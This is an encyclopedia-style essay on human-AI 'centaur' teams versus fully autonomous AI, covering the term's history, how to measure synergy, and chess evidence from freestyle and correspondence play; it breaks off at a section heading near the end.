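# Human-AI centaurs as an alternative to fully autonomous AI

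## What is a centaur, and when does its human contribute real capability?

In writing about AI, a centaur is a team of people and AI systems that work together. The people shape the content of the work, not just start it or approve it at the end. A fully autonomous AI system instead carries a task from instruction to result with no human contribution in between. A scientist who gives an AI system a question and reads the finished analysis has used fully autonomous AI. If she reads the first results, drops half the measurements and changes the hypothesis, she and the system are a centaur. The boundary is not sharp. A reviewer who only presses "reject" contributes very little, but one who also explains why has shaped the next draft.

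Supporters of centaurs claim that human-AI teams can outperform AI working alone on long, ambiguous tasks such as research and software design, because the human contributes ability and not only permission. Others doubt this because AI systems now do many parts of this work better than most people, and a weaker partner can make good work worse as well as better.

### Where the word comes from

The name comes from the creature of Greek myth with a human head and torso on a horse's body, and its use for people joined to machines is older than the computer. Wilton (2026), in *centaur / reverse centaur*, asked about its origin on the American Dialect Society's mailing list, and another member, Garson O'Toole, found that Booth Tarkington had applied it to racing drivers and stunt fliers in a 1929 book. In 1969 the columnist Max Lerner warned against a new centaur, half man and half computer. By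 2001 chess players were using the word for a person who plays with a computer's help, and by 2003 the chess publisher ChessBase had a "Centaur Room" on its website. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, played in the first event of this kind, which History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event* places in León, Spain, in June 1998. Many accounts credit him with the term, but Wilton could neither confirm nor refute this, and he seems to have called the game "advanced chess" himself.

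The word passed from chess to the US military. In November 2015 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, made "human-machine teaming" central to the Pentagon's plan for staying ahead of rival powers, using a chess tournament as his example. Scharre (2015), in *Human-Machine Combat Teaming*, explicitly argued that because mixed teams are the best at chess, they will be the best in combat. Breaking Defense's *Centaur Army* (2015) said the idea appealed because armed forces are uneasy about letting robots decide to use lethal force, and because a human and a machine together might fight better than either would alone. The unease could remain even if mixed teams turned out not to fight better. Work made exceptions for missile defence and cyber attack, where events move too fast for a person to take part.

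Management writers use "centaur" for office work. In *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships* (2026), a centaur is an arrangement in which the human frames the problem, directs the work and keeps final authority, as when a hospital leader uses AI forecasts to allocate capacity but makes the final judgement herself. Spyridon Samothrakis used the term "reverse centaur" in 2021 for low-paid people who help machines, and the writer Cory Doctorow has since taken it up.

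### Capability, authority and information about what people want

The management definition does not distinguish between several things a person may contribute, only some of which improve the work. One is capability, the power to improve the result. Another is authority, which means that someone accountable makes the decision. A third is information about what people want, which the AI system needs to pursue the right goal.

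Suppose a hospital wants a tool to analyse its waiting times. An AI system writes the code, and a hospital analyst works with it for three weeks. At the end she signs the release form, and she will have to answer for the tool if it misleads the board. She therefore has authority over the release, but if the tool was already finished, her signature doesn't change it.

She also tells the system that ward managers care more about the longest waits than the average, and that they want a chart they can print on Mondays. Knowing what the managers want makes the tool more useful. But she could have included this in the instruction on the first day, and a fully autonomous system given the same instruction would have benefited just as much.

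In the second week she notices that the design counts every transfer between wards as a new arrival, so a patient who waits nine hours in three places appears as three short waits. She has the system record transfers differently before it builds anything more. The AI had the same data and brief but had missed the problem. She has contributed capability here, and the tool is better than the one the AI would have made alone.

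A fair comparison gives the AI working alone the same brief as the team. Once it does, what the analyst knows about the managers' wishes helps both sides equally, and her signature helps neither, so only her capability can put the team ahead. (A veto that reliably stops bad releases does improve results, but then it is her judgement of the tool that does the work, and another person with the same title and worse judgement would add nothing.)

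Two cases are harder to classify. In the first, people can't say what they want until they see a draft, so the brief can't include it. A team that includes a user will then do better than a system that nobody is allowed to talk to. This advantage is real, but it comes from the user knowing her own wishes, and someone with no skill in software design could supply it. The second case is knowledge of facts. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) discusses a model in which human and AI make different errors because one has information the other lacks or one handles the same information better. An analyst who knows that the wards changed their definition of "admitted" in March improves the result. That counts as capability, but it lasts only until somebody writes the fact down where the AI can read it.

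Authority still matters. *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships* argues that some decisions depend so heavily on visible human responsibility that an organisation should keep AI out of them altogether. A hospital may reasonably insist on the analyst's signature for the sake of accountability, even if her involvement makes the tool slightly worse, but it should not then describe the arrangement as a way to get better tools.

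### Augmentation and synergy

We can tell whether a human contributes capability by comparing the scores of the human alone, the AI alone, and the two together. Suppose a panel marks a hospital's waiting-time tools out of 100, and the analyst alone gets 60, the AI alone gets 80, and the team gets 75. This is augmentation, which means that the team does better than the human alone. It isn't synergy, which would require the team to do better than the AI alone as well. If the hospital wants only the best tool, it should leave the job to the AI. If the team had scored 84, there would be synergy and the hospital would have a reason to keep the analyst involved.

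A study that measured only the 60 and the 75 would report a large gain from working with AI, which would be accurate but useless for deciding between a centaur and an autonomous system. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a survey of chess research that takes the distinction from 2024 work by Vaccaro and colleagues, therefore recommends that researchers measure all three scores wherever they can. Researchers can't detect synergy without an AI-only arm, in which the AI does the task without a human.

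The same confusion is common outside research. Fortune (2025) quotes the saying that AI won't take your job but a human using AI will, and treats it as shorthand for the belief that centaurs beat both humans and AI. Taken literally, the saying compares a person who has AI with a person who does not, so it could be true of every job in which AI alone does best. Fortune reports that a growing body of research finds AI alone does best in many areas.

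Many papers call synergy "complementarity", and Ferrario and colleagues give it a formal definition. Let L stand for loss, the amount of error each party makes on a set of cases with known answers. The team achieves complementarity on those cases exactly when

L(team) < min{ L(human), L(AI) }.

If we count marks lost as error, the invented scores become errors of 40 for the analyst, 20 for the AI and 25 for the team. The team fails the test because its error is not below 20, the smaller of the two solo errors.

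Ferrario and colleagues point out that the definition leaves out a lot. It is pass or fail, so a team that beats the AI by a tenth of a mark counts the same as one that beats it by fifteen marks. It is also relative, so a bad analyst and a bad AI can pass by doing slightly better together than either does alone. It ignores the hours the human spent, and a gain on average can hide a loss for some group of patients. It also needs correct answers to compare with, which are only available afterward. A biopsy can supply the answer for a skin lesion, but a waiting-time tool has no correct answer of that kind, so the example needed a panel, whose own tastes affect the scores.

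### Ambiguous tasks and long-horizon tasks

The claim for centaurs concerns tasks that are both ambiguous and long-horizon. A task is ambiguous if its goal or standard of success is not fully stated at the start. A long-horizon task takes a skilled person days or more, and it becomes clear only late in the task whether early choices were good.

People often confuse ambiguity with length because research and design tasks usually have both, but either can occur without the other. A letter of condolence to a colleague takes ten minutes to write, but no instructions define what would make it good. Translating a large program into another programming language may take a skilled programmer months, but the new version only has to pass every test the old one passed, and a computer can check at any time how much of it works. The work on the hospital's tool is both ambiguous and long. So is a research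 programme in which a scientist picks a question in the first week and learns two years later whether it was worth asking.

Ambiguous tasks and long tasks also give a person different ways to contribute. On an ambiguous task, the human may understand better than the AI what would count as success, even when the job takes only ten minutes. On a long task, she may catch an early mistake before weeks of work depend on it, even when everybody agrees on the goal. So when an AI system completes a month of translation and passes every test, this shows that it can work for a long time toward a precisely defined goal, but it is very little evidence that the system can choose a good goal.

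King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, lists what human scientists still do better than machines. One item is "the identification of questions that are important rather than merely tractable", a capability that matters most when the goal is open. Another capability is tacit understanding of experiments, which helps even when the goal is exact. The list also includes moral responsibility, which is a matter of authority rather than capability. It may be a good reason to keep a scientist in charge of a laboratory, but it is no reason to expect that the scientist will improve the experiments.

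### The case for centaurs, and the view that they are a phase

Saghafian and Idan (2024), in *Effective Generative AI*, argue that the future of AI in many fields lies with centaurs and not with what they call pure AI. They grant that statistical rules beat human intuition when nothing constrains the decision. When data are incomplete or time is short, intuition can do better, so a combination of the two should cope with both situations. They list six advantages for centaurs:

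- people can interpret the output more easily;
- users resist the advice less;
- the system can move beyond correlations towards causes;
- it does better where the output ought to resemble human behaviour;
- it can learn goals that are hard to define;
- it copes better with flawed training data.

Easier interpretation and less resistance mostly affect whether people accept an answer rather than whether the answer is good. The point about goals comes closest to the claim about ambiguous tasks. When nobody can write the objective as a formula, developers can have the system learn it from people's preferences or demonstrations. None of the six advantages concerns how long a task takes.

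Their best evidence comes from work with the Mayo Clinic on reducing hospital readmissions among transplant recipients. The centaur performed best, followed by the algorithm and then the human experts. Even the best expert did much worse than the algorithm, yet adding the experts' intuition improved the algorithm's performance. This is synergy, measured against AI alone, and it shows that a much weaker partner can still contribute.

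The experts added it in an unusual way, however. In the technique that Saghafian and Idan associate with this work, developers train one model to predict what the experts would say about a patient. They then feed its prediction into a second model, which also learns from the data, and limit how much weight the prediction can have. No doctor is needed after training. Saghafian and Idan even count chatbots as centaurs when developers have trained them on human preferences, and by that standard an AI system working on its own can be a centaur. So the Mayo result is good evidence that the experts' judgement contained something the patient data did not, but it does not show whether a person working beside a finished system would add anything further.

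Human intuition is probably less reliable on long tasks. Saghafian and Idan accept psychologists' finding that intuition deserves trust only when it rests on rich, repeated experience in a stable environment with reliable feedback. A doctor who sees hundreds of similar patients may meet that condition, but a scientist who chooses a research direction four or five times in a career, and waits years for each result, probably does not. Saghafian and Idan also concede that centaurs are not always superior, because a system that learns from human judgement can pick up human biases, and on some tasks closer agreement with people is associated with worse performance.

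In *How To Become A Centaur*, Case (2018) makes the popular argument that humans and machines are strong on different dimensions of intelligence, so a pair can beat either alone. Case answers the worry that AI will catch up on every dimension by citing the "No Free Lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. This is weak support because most possible problems are ones nobody will ever want to solve. The theorem is compatible with a machine that beats people at all the problems they care about.

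The opposing view accepts that human involvement helps for a while. Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'* reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks software engineers and AI currently do better together than either does alone, but that this period may be "very brief". King is working towards a similar end in science. He thinks machines can already automate the individual components of scientific work and that the remaining problem is to integrate them. He describes progress towards automating Nobel-quality discoveries, a goal set for 2050, as ahead of schedule.

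On this view, a human can stop contributing capability without losing any skill. Suppose the analyst's team scores 84 this year against 80 for the AI alone, and next year a new model scores 95 alone and 90 with her help. She is as skilled as before and may even have improved, but her changes now lower the team's score by five marks. Synergy therefore depends on the particular person, model and kind of task, and a measurement of it can go out of date with the next model release. Amodei cites chess as a precedent, saying that a human checking the computer's moves could once beat the computer alone but no longer can. Scharre drew the opposite lesson from chess in 2015.

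## What happened to human-engine teams in chess?

Chess has the longest competitive record of people working with AI. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then world champion. A year later Kasparov tried playing with the help of a chess engine, a program that evaluates positions and chooses moves. Kasparov (2010) wrote that the idea was to create "the highest level of chess ever played".

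At León in June 1998, Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a six-game match in which each had an hour per game and could consult the engine Fritz 5. They drew 3–3. León hosted more of these matches, and Viswanathan Anand won three in a row before losing to Vladimir Kramnik in 2002. Both players always had an engine, and no engine played alone, so the matches could not show whether a grandmaster with an engine played better than the engine by itself.

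Freestyle chess made it possible to compare human-engine teams with engines playing alone. Players may use any help, including engines, databases and other people, or let an engine play by itself. (The name now also refers to an unrelated variant with randomised openings.) Between 2005 and 2008, the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi paid for eight online tournaments, known as the PAL/CSS tournaments, which the German magazine Computer-Schach und Spiele ran on ChessBase's server.

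### The 2005 tournament

The favourite in the first event was Hydra, a special-purpose machine from Abu Dhabi that later the same month beat Michael Adams, ranked seventh in the world, by 5½ to ½. Two versions of Hydra entered the tournament, and neither qualified for the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). The 16-processor version played without human help and scored 3½ out of 8. The 32-processor version had human help and scored 4, but its team had installed it two days before the start and had not fully tested it.

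Six of the eight quarter-finalists in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament were titled players with computers. The only unassisted engine among them, Dieb Fritz, lost to the grandmaster Vladimir Kosyrev, who had a weaker machine. At that point, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) concluded that a grandmaster with a computer was the most powerful chess player on the planet.

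Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the tournament as "ZackS", beating the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov and his partner 2½–1½ in the final. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their ratings as 1685 and 1398. On chess's Elo scale, a player who is 200 points stronger scores about 75 percent, and some of the grandmasters in the event were 1,000 points above the pair. Some spectators suspected that Kasparov was secretly helping them, which he denied.

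Cramton and Stephen described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They used three ordinary computers. For each move they usually picked three or fewer candidates, either from their own experience or from moves on which the engines agreed. They each explored different lines, and when one found something strong, they looked at it together and compared the engines' evaluations, mainly from Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. They admitted that they had trouble with very complex positions because they had too little time.

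The third game of the final, the only one not drawn, shows what the pair added. Stephen had tried the opening in hundreds of games on the server and had found a sharp 16th move in a correspondence game. When he played it, the pair had more time than they started with, because each move earned them 15 seconds, while Dobrov had about 54 of his 60 minutes left. On move 23, almost every engine ranked a quiet pawn move first. The pair moved their queen instead, because they judged that Dobrov would then have to misplace his own queen before he could advance his centre pawns.

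Kasparov later summarized the result as a formula in a 2010 essay, which *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition* quotes. He wrote that "weak human + machine + better process" had beaten a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, a strong human with a machine and an inferior process.

The reports from 2005 support part of this. The winners were weak tournament players who handled their engines very well, but they were experienced at this kind of chess. Stephen told ChessBase during the event that he had played over 10,000 engine games on the server, and the pair listed opening preparation and knowledge of how each engine tended to play among their main strengths. Much of this was expertise they had built up before the tournament, and "process" is a misleading word for it. Kasparov also wrote that Hydra was no match for a strong human with a weak laptop, but he didn't mention that the larger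 Hydra had human help and untested software.

The 2005 result also came from only one tournament. Cramton and Stephen kept entering, but by October 2006 they had not repeated their success, according to ChessBase's *Fall of the favourites in PAL/CSS Freestyle*. By then Stephen had reached another final under a new name, as an engine player. In July 2007, after 65 rated games, ZackS was 33rd on the Freestyle rating list. If their process was better than everyone else's in 2005, either it was only slightly better or their rivals soon caught up.

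The German correspondence grandmaster Arno Nickel had also beaten Hydra, in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move. With help from other engines, he won both games of a six-month match against an older version of Hydra. He then drew a third game, which ended in December 2005, against the 32-processor version that had crushed Adams. Nickel's rating in ordinary chess never went above 2128, far below a grandmaster's. So a modest player with engines and months to think could do what one of the world's best players could not do alone. This is strong evidence of augmentation but weaker evidence of synergy, because there were only three games and nobody tested Nickel's engines against Hydra without him, with the same amount of time.

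### Unassisted engines from 2006 to 2008

Engines playing alone did much better in the second tournament, in spring 2006. Nickel (2006) reported in *Freestyle tournament* that Vigi Varkey, a programmer unknown in chess, entered the engine Rybka on an ordinary PC and let it play without him. It scored 7½ out of 8 in the main stage and finished a point and a half ahead of the other 145 entries. Only 24 entrants let their engines play alone throughout, compared with nearly 100 centaurs, yet four of the eight finalists were pure engines. The organisers had shortened the clock to 45 minutes plus 5 seconds a move, and Nickel thought this might have hurt the humans, since even a grandmaster needs time to find a plan that is not too risky against a computer. The organisers returned to the longer clock for the third event.

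Hydra won the 2006 final, but it's unclear whether this counts as a win for an engine alone. Nickel's preview seems to count Hydra among the four pure engines, yet a year later Nickel (2007), in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, wondered whether an engine-only player was about to win the title for the first time. The other titles went to individuals or small teams. Vasik Rajlich, who wrote Rybka, led the team that won twice.

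The engine that prompted Nickel's question was a copy of Rybka running on 32 processors, entered as "Mission Control". It came first among 112 entrants in the main stage of the sixth tournament in June 2007. About half of the entrants let their engines play automatically. Three weeks later, it came sixth in the ten-player final with 4 points out of 9, while the Rajlich team scored 6.

*Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) analysed Mission Control's first-round loss. The English team Flyingfatman, playing White, chose a sharp opening and on move 21 played a fairly new move that was not in Mission Control's opening book, the store of prepared moves that an engine plays without calculating. Mission Control's engine, Rybka, kept replying quickly in a position that needed a long search. Three moves later White made a quiet bishop move that worked only because of a sacrifice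 several moves further on. The sacrifice was deeper than Rybka was searching, and by the time Rybka found it the game was lost. Mission Control resigned after its 26th move.

Here the people clearly contributed, but a good part of their contribution was scouting, which helps only against a rival whose habits a team can study. They knew which opponent they would face and had three weeks to prepare. In 2014, Nickel wrote that the centaurs' advantage over engines had been larger in round-robin finals than in open stages, where players learn their next opponent at short notice.

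The final did not cleanly separate centaurs from engines either. International master Dennis Breder, who finished level on points with second place, played as a centaur in only two of his nine games. Flyingfatman had let its engine play unaided for the first six rounds of the main stage, then switched to centaur play for the last day.

### Regan's study of the moves

Tournament results depend on pairings, preparation and computer crashes. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and international master, avoided some of this noise by judging the moves themselves. For *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he used Stockfish 4, an engine released in August 2013, to compare 850 performances from the PAL/CSS tournaments with 849 by computers alone from the same years. A performance is one entrant's games in an event, with at least 100 moves to judge. Of the computer performances, 425 came from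 international computer competitions and 424 from CEGT, a series of long test matches between engines that Regan cut into ten-game segments.

He used three measures of quality. The simplest is the percentage of moves that match Stockfish's first choice. The other two start from the error of a move:

error = value of Stockfish's best move − value of the move played.

Engines express these values in pawns. If Stockfish rates its top move +0.40 and the player's move +0.30, the error is a tenth of a pawn. Regan averaged the errors over all moves except those in positions where one side was already more than three pawns ahead. He then repeated the calculation, scaling each error to how lopsided the position was, because people make larger raw errors when either side is ahead, even by half a pawn.

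| Measure | Result for Freestyle against computers alone, 2005–2008 |
| --- | --- |
| Moves matching Stockfish's first choice | Freestyle had 8 of the top 10 performances, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100 |
| Average raw error per move | Freestyle fell just short of half the top places |
| Average scaled error per move | Freestyle fell just short of half the top places |

Freestyle players thus found Stockfish's exact choice more often than computers did, but lost no less value per move. Both can be true because many positions have several almost equally good moves, and a player who picks the second-best fails to match but loses almost nothing. Teams that compared several engines and played the move most of them chose would probably match a later engine often, but this would not make them much stronger. The error measures matter more for choosing between a centaur and an engine, and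 they show no advantage for centaurs.

Regan traced the computers' good error figures to the CEGT matches, whose figures were better than those of all the other computer events of the period. Time limits may explain part of this. CEGT engines had two hours for their first 40 moves, while Freestyle entrants had 45 to 90 minutes for the whole game, plus 5 to 30 seconds per move.

Regan acknowledged that Stockfish, which he used to evaluate the moves, rarely spent more than 20 seconds on each one, much less than the players had. He argued that it could still rank overall quality, much as someone can use a net to compare how many particles float in two lakes even if most of them slip through. An earlier version of the study had used Rybka 3, which could have favoured the many Freestyle teams that played with older versions of Rybka. Switching to Stockfish avoided that problem because only its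 ancestor, Glaurung, existed in those years.

Another difficulty is that Regan's Freestyle data mix centaurs with unaided engines. The data cover whole tournaments, which included Varkey's Rybka, Mission Control and dozens of other engines that played without human help. Because he compared this mixed field with engines, any benefit or harm from the human players would look smaller than it was.

### Freestyle events from 2014 to 2017

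The Freestyle Battle of 2014 provides the most direct comparison between centaurs and engines. Thirty invited players met in a round robin, with 90 minutes each plus 15 seconds a move. Before every round, they could choose to play as centaurs or let an engine play alone. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014), by the tournament director, gives the score after 18 of the 29 rounds. Centaurs had played pure engines 96 times and led 53½–42½, with 24 wins, 59 draws and 13 losses.

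That is synergy if it holds up, but the evidence is weak. If the two sides were equally strong, 37 decisive games would split at least as unevenly as 24 to 13 about one time in ten. The centaurs also played White, which moves first, in 54 of the 96 games. They scored 65 percent with White and about 44 percent with Black, so they would have scored about 54 percent if they had played each colour equally often, an edge of roughly 30 Elo points. Nickel concluded that the advantage came mainly from exploiting the opening and almost vanished when a centaur gained nothing there.

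Hardware complicates the comparison further. Two entrants from Abu Dhabi ran a private engine called Cryptic on machines with 16 and 20 processor cores. In 30 games against centaurs, it won four, lost four and drew 22, so the centaurs' whole lead came from games against the other engines. Players also chose their own equipment and mode of play, so better-prepared people may have preferred to play as centaurs.

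Nickel also described a game in which human supervision failed. Erdogan Günes could have won with a queen check that prepared a rook sacrifice, but several engines rated the check as no better than a draw. He trusted them and traded into an equal ending. In later tests, Stockfish needed three minutes to find the winning check, and Houdini took 80 minutes to rate it even slightly above the alternatives. Günes had spent three and a half minutes on the move. Either knowing when to distrust the engines or using a different one would have helped him.

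Intagrand, a centaur team, won the Freestyle Battle 2014 with 20½ points out of 29, a point ahead of Alvin Alcala (The Week in Chess, *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*, 2014). Intagrand had four members, including a specialist in opening books, while Alcala played alone (Ang, *Portrait of Alvin Alcala*, 2014).

By 2017 even this small edge was hard to find. According to one account of the standings in that year's $20,000 Ultimate Challenge, an engine called Zor finished first and the best centaur third. But in *$20,000 ICUC*, a forum discussion of the event, Ozymandias seems to describe the top two as centaurs, so Zor's win is likely but not certain. He believed that centaurs still played better than engines, but he called the gap between the leading centaurs and the best engines negligible and said that playing as a centaur had become "more a question of style than one of strength".

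Thomas Zipproth, who built opening books for engines, wrote in the same discussion that most wins had come from mistakes in those books or from games against a small group of weak entrants. Some of the weakest had played mostly as centaurs. With so many draws, he said, a mouse slip or a lost connection could affect results more than the quality of the chess. Another participant, Jef Kaan, still thought he did better as a centaur because he could choose an aggressive move from among several that the engines rated about equal, though he too expected this to get harder. Kasparov remained more hopeful, and said in 2017 that a centaur with the right operator could still outperform the best machines.

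### Correspondence chess

If people need time to improve on an engine, correspondence chess should suit them best. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows engines, and its strongest players run them for days on a single position.

Jon Edwards, an American who won the federation's 32nd world championship, describes what he thinks he adds to his engines in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (Edwards, 2023). He says he directs the search and uses the engines to test his ideas. He picks openings that lead to fixed pawn structures, where pieces can manoeuvre for a long time behind pawns that hardly move, because he thinks engines are weakest at long-term planning in such positions. He also has his engines re-examine moves they have rejected.

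Edwards's best example is a game he won in 2017 against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion. On move 12 he played a bishop move that engines had rejected because it appeared to lose a knight, but it allowed a winning bishop sacrifice a few moves later. An engine analyzing the position at move 12 would go on rejecting the idea for days, but when Edwards set up the position after the sacrifice, the engine evaluated it as winning for White. He knew where to look because he had written a book about that sacrifice. Edwards added capability here by finding a good move that the engine alone had missed.

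Engines later began to evaluate positions with neural networks, which made them much stronger. Edwards is more pessimistic in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), where he suggests that slow manoeuvring in fixed structures may be the main hope left for humans. He illustrates this with his game against Sergey Osipov in the 32nd final.

By move 27 the pawns were locked and Edwards had a plan in four steps. He wanted to induce Osipov to push his b-pawn, on the queen's side, down to b3. White could then double his rooks on the other side of the board and, Edwards believed, overwhelm Black. The first step was easy. Edwards then shuffled his pieces for 37 moves until Osipov pushed the pawn to b5. Edwards thought he could force it one square further, but only by playing more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and 50 such moves are enough for a draw. He tried another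 route, and the game ended in a draw on move 119.

Edwards presents the game as an example of a human planning further ahead than the engines could calculate. He may be right, but the game ended in a draw, like almost all his others in the final, before the plan reached the stage that would have shown whether it worked.

The 17 players in the final each played one another once, and 119 of the 136 games were drawn. Steffen Bock lost 13 of the 17 decisive games. A contributor to the US Chess forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion* ran a couple of those losses through Stockfish, found the final positions even, and guessed that Bock had special circumstances. The other 16 players drew 116 of their 120 games against each other. Edwards won two games, one of them against Bock, and said that one of the two wins came from a clerical error. He tied for first with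 three others and took the title on tie-break.

The 34th final began in December 2024. In *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, submitted to the federation's 2026 congress and dated 23 August, Tani (2026) wrote that 54 percent of the final's games had finished and that all of them were draws. Games in which one side is pressing for a win probably last longer, so some of the unfinished ones may still produce a winner.

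This run of draws shows that none of these teams can beat the others, but the people might still be preventing losses that an engine alone would suffer. Edwards believes they are, and credits the draws to the large amount of time the players put in. He dismisses as fantasy the idea that somebody running Stockfish on a laptop could hold a correspondence grandmaster to a draw, and challenges those who believe it to prove it.

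The results of correspondence chess finals can't show whether humans add anything to the engines, because every entrant is a person using engines and no engine plays alone as a control. The nearest comparison comes from engine-only contests. Regan's *The New Chess World Champion* (2014) reports that 53 of 64 games were drawn in that season's final of a leading engine championship, so strong engines draw most of their games without human help. Edwards blames the Russian team's poor result in a correspondence olympiad mainly on sanctions that cut its players off from powerful computers. If he is right, the players' skill could not make up for weaker machines.

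### Go

Go offers much less evidence. In December 2014 Regan wrote that people still had some breathing room against machines at Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) described AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, using no human games or knowledge beyond the rules. Within 24 hours it had reached a superhuman level in all three and beaten a world-champion program in each. In chess, human-engine teams could plausibly claim to beat engines alone for well over a decade after Deep Blue's victory. In Go, machines went from trailing the best players to far surpassing them within about three years, which left little time for mixed teams to build a comparable record.

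## Is chess a fair test of human-AI teams?

Chess engines caught up with human-engine teams, and many people expect the same to happen in other kinds of work. Whether chess supports that prediction depends on what a person could have added to the engine's play. The hospital analyst in the earlier example can change the purpose of her waiting-time tool, tell the AI something it doesn't know, or notice that the tool is designed to measure the wrong thing. A chess player can do almost none of this, because the rules fix these things before the game starts.

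Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, called chess an ideal problem to start with because its allowed moves and ultimate goal were sharply defined, and because it was neither trivial nor too difficult. These properties made chess convenient for a machine, but they also remove what a human partner might contribute.

### What the rules fix in advance

Every game of chess has the same goal, checkmate, so players have almost no choice of aim beyond whether to risk a loss for a win or settle for a draw. Chess therefore doesn't test the ability to pick important questions, which King counts among the remaining strengths of human scientists. Players also know the goal from the start, whereas people often discover what they want from software only when they see a draft.

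Both players in a chess game also see the whole board and know every earlier move, so a person has no outside context to add. In *What's left for humans?*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives venture capital as an example of work where success depends partly on private knowledge, and says he sees no path for AI to win where people closely guard the critical knowledge.

The closest thing to private knowledge in chess is knowledge of the opponent. In Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013), the economist Tyler Cowen mentions that a person who knows an engine's opening book can prepare a trap for it. Such scouting explained much of the centaurs' edge in the Freestyle finals, so people helped most when they had information from outside the board. But hidden information alone may not be enough to give mixed teams an edge. Poker players can't see each other's cards, and Cowen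 links to a source which claims that mixed teams don't beat the machine at poker either.

The list of legal moves is also short, at about 30 in a typical position by Shannon's estimate. A person can tell an engine which of those moves to examine for longer, as Jon Edwards did against Lobanov, but can't add a move to the list. Chess therefore rules out the analyst's best contribution, which was to change the problem the AI was solving.

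A longer list of moves would not restore this freedom, because players still could not invent moves of their own. In 2014, Regan's *The New Chess World Champion* pointed to Arimaa, a board game in which one turn consists of four separate motions, so a player has far more options than in chess. People were then still comfortably defending a $12,000 prize against programs, but a program won it the next year.

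### Results, practice and the clock

A finished chess game has an exact, immediately known result, so nobody has to judge whether the winner's play was good. In research and design, judging the work can take longer than doing it. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a diet of bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose and years to test.

According to Wei's "verifier's law", the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that help: everyone agrees what a good solution is, a solution can be checked in seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the check tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked on a continuous scale. Chess has the first four, and a win rate over many games provides the fifth.

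These properties allow an engine to practise without limit. AlphaZero needed no human games because the rules scored every game it played against itself. This takes away the value of a person's experience. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards describes a game he played against Carlos Cruzado Duenas before engines used neural networks. He reached a position from a 2014 opening book that recommended castling. Engines of the time agreed, since castling kept White a pawn ahead, but Black could then set up a blockade and draw. Edwards moved a rook instead and won a long endgame that the engines could not foresee. He thinks that engines with neural networks have since closed off most such chances. An AI system can't practise choosing a research direction in the same way, because it can't replay the next ten years a million times, though a scientist making that choice also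 has little experience to draw on.

Time limits also affect how much a person can contribute. Cowen reported a discussion among computer chess enthusiasts in 2013, some of whom thought that people no longer added anything in 90-minute games but still did when they had a day for each move. He wrote that at high speed, human attempts to improve on the engine may be just noise or may do harm. A person who needs an hour to understand a position can't contribute in three minutes, but most research and design work allows an hour for thought.

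### The draw ceiling

Correspondence players have plenty of time, but players who come close to perfection have almost no way to show that one of them is better. Shannon pointed out that every chess position is in principle won, drawn or lost. If the starting position is a draw, as master games suggested to him, two perfect players would draw every game.

Glickman (2025), in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*, reports that about 95 percent of correspondence games between top-rated players end in draws. He analysed 149,731 games from 2016 to 2022 between players whose ratings differed by exactly 50 points. Draws became steadily more likely as the players' average strength rose, levelling off slightly at the very top, where a draw was nearly inevitable. The old rating system could hardly separate the best players any more, and the correspondence federation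 adopted Glickman's replacement in 2023. More recently, Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, put the share of draws at around 98 percent in many tournaments. Top engines have the same problem, with a draw rate of 95 percent compared with 65 to 75 percent for elite human players, according to *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* (2026).

A draw rate of 98 percent can hide a lot. Suppose that centaurs played a long match against engines and won every game that wasn't a draw. Their average score per game would be

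0.98 × ½ + 0.02 × 1 = 0.51,

which corresponds to a lead of only about 7 Elo points. If they won three decisive games for each one they lost, it would take roughly 30 decisive games to show this with any confidence, and so about 1,500 games in all. The world championship final that Edwards won had 136.

A large enough edge still shows in match results. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) recounts that AlphaZero beat Stockfish in a 100-game match with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. That is a score of 64 percent, or a lead of about 100 Elo points. So the ceiling could hide a small edge for centaurs but not a large one, and it is not evidence that they have even a small one.

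An edge that never wins a game has no value within chess, and matters only when someone uses chess to draw conclusions about other work. A research programme has no known best result that every competent team reaches, so a small advantage in judgement could keep improving the results even if it is invisible in chess.

Correspondence players have begun trying to get around the ceiling. Nickel's article announced a tournament of 13 players and 78 games, starting in November 2025, to test a scoring system by the Slovenian physicist Venceslav Rutar. A win scores 5–0, a draw in which one side has more material scores 3–1, and an equal draw scores 2–2. Another event uses unbalanced openings like those in engine championships. In Uski's (2025) forum thread, *ICCF tries to value draws*, one of the entrants, Harvey Williamson, welcomed a tournament where 99 percent of the games would not be draws.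 If the organisers of such an event also let unaided engines enter, with equal hardware and time, they could find out whether the people still add anything.

For now, people in centaur teams have too little time to help in fast games, and in slow games the engines are so accurate that any help has almost no visible effect.

### Chess beside other kinds of work

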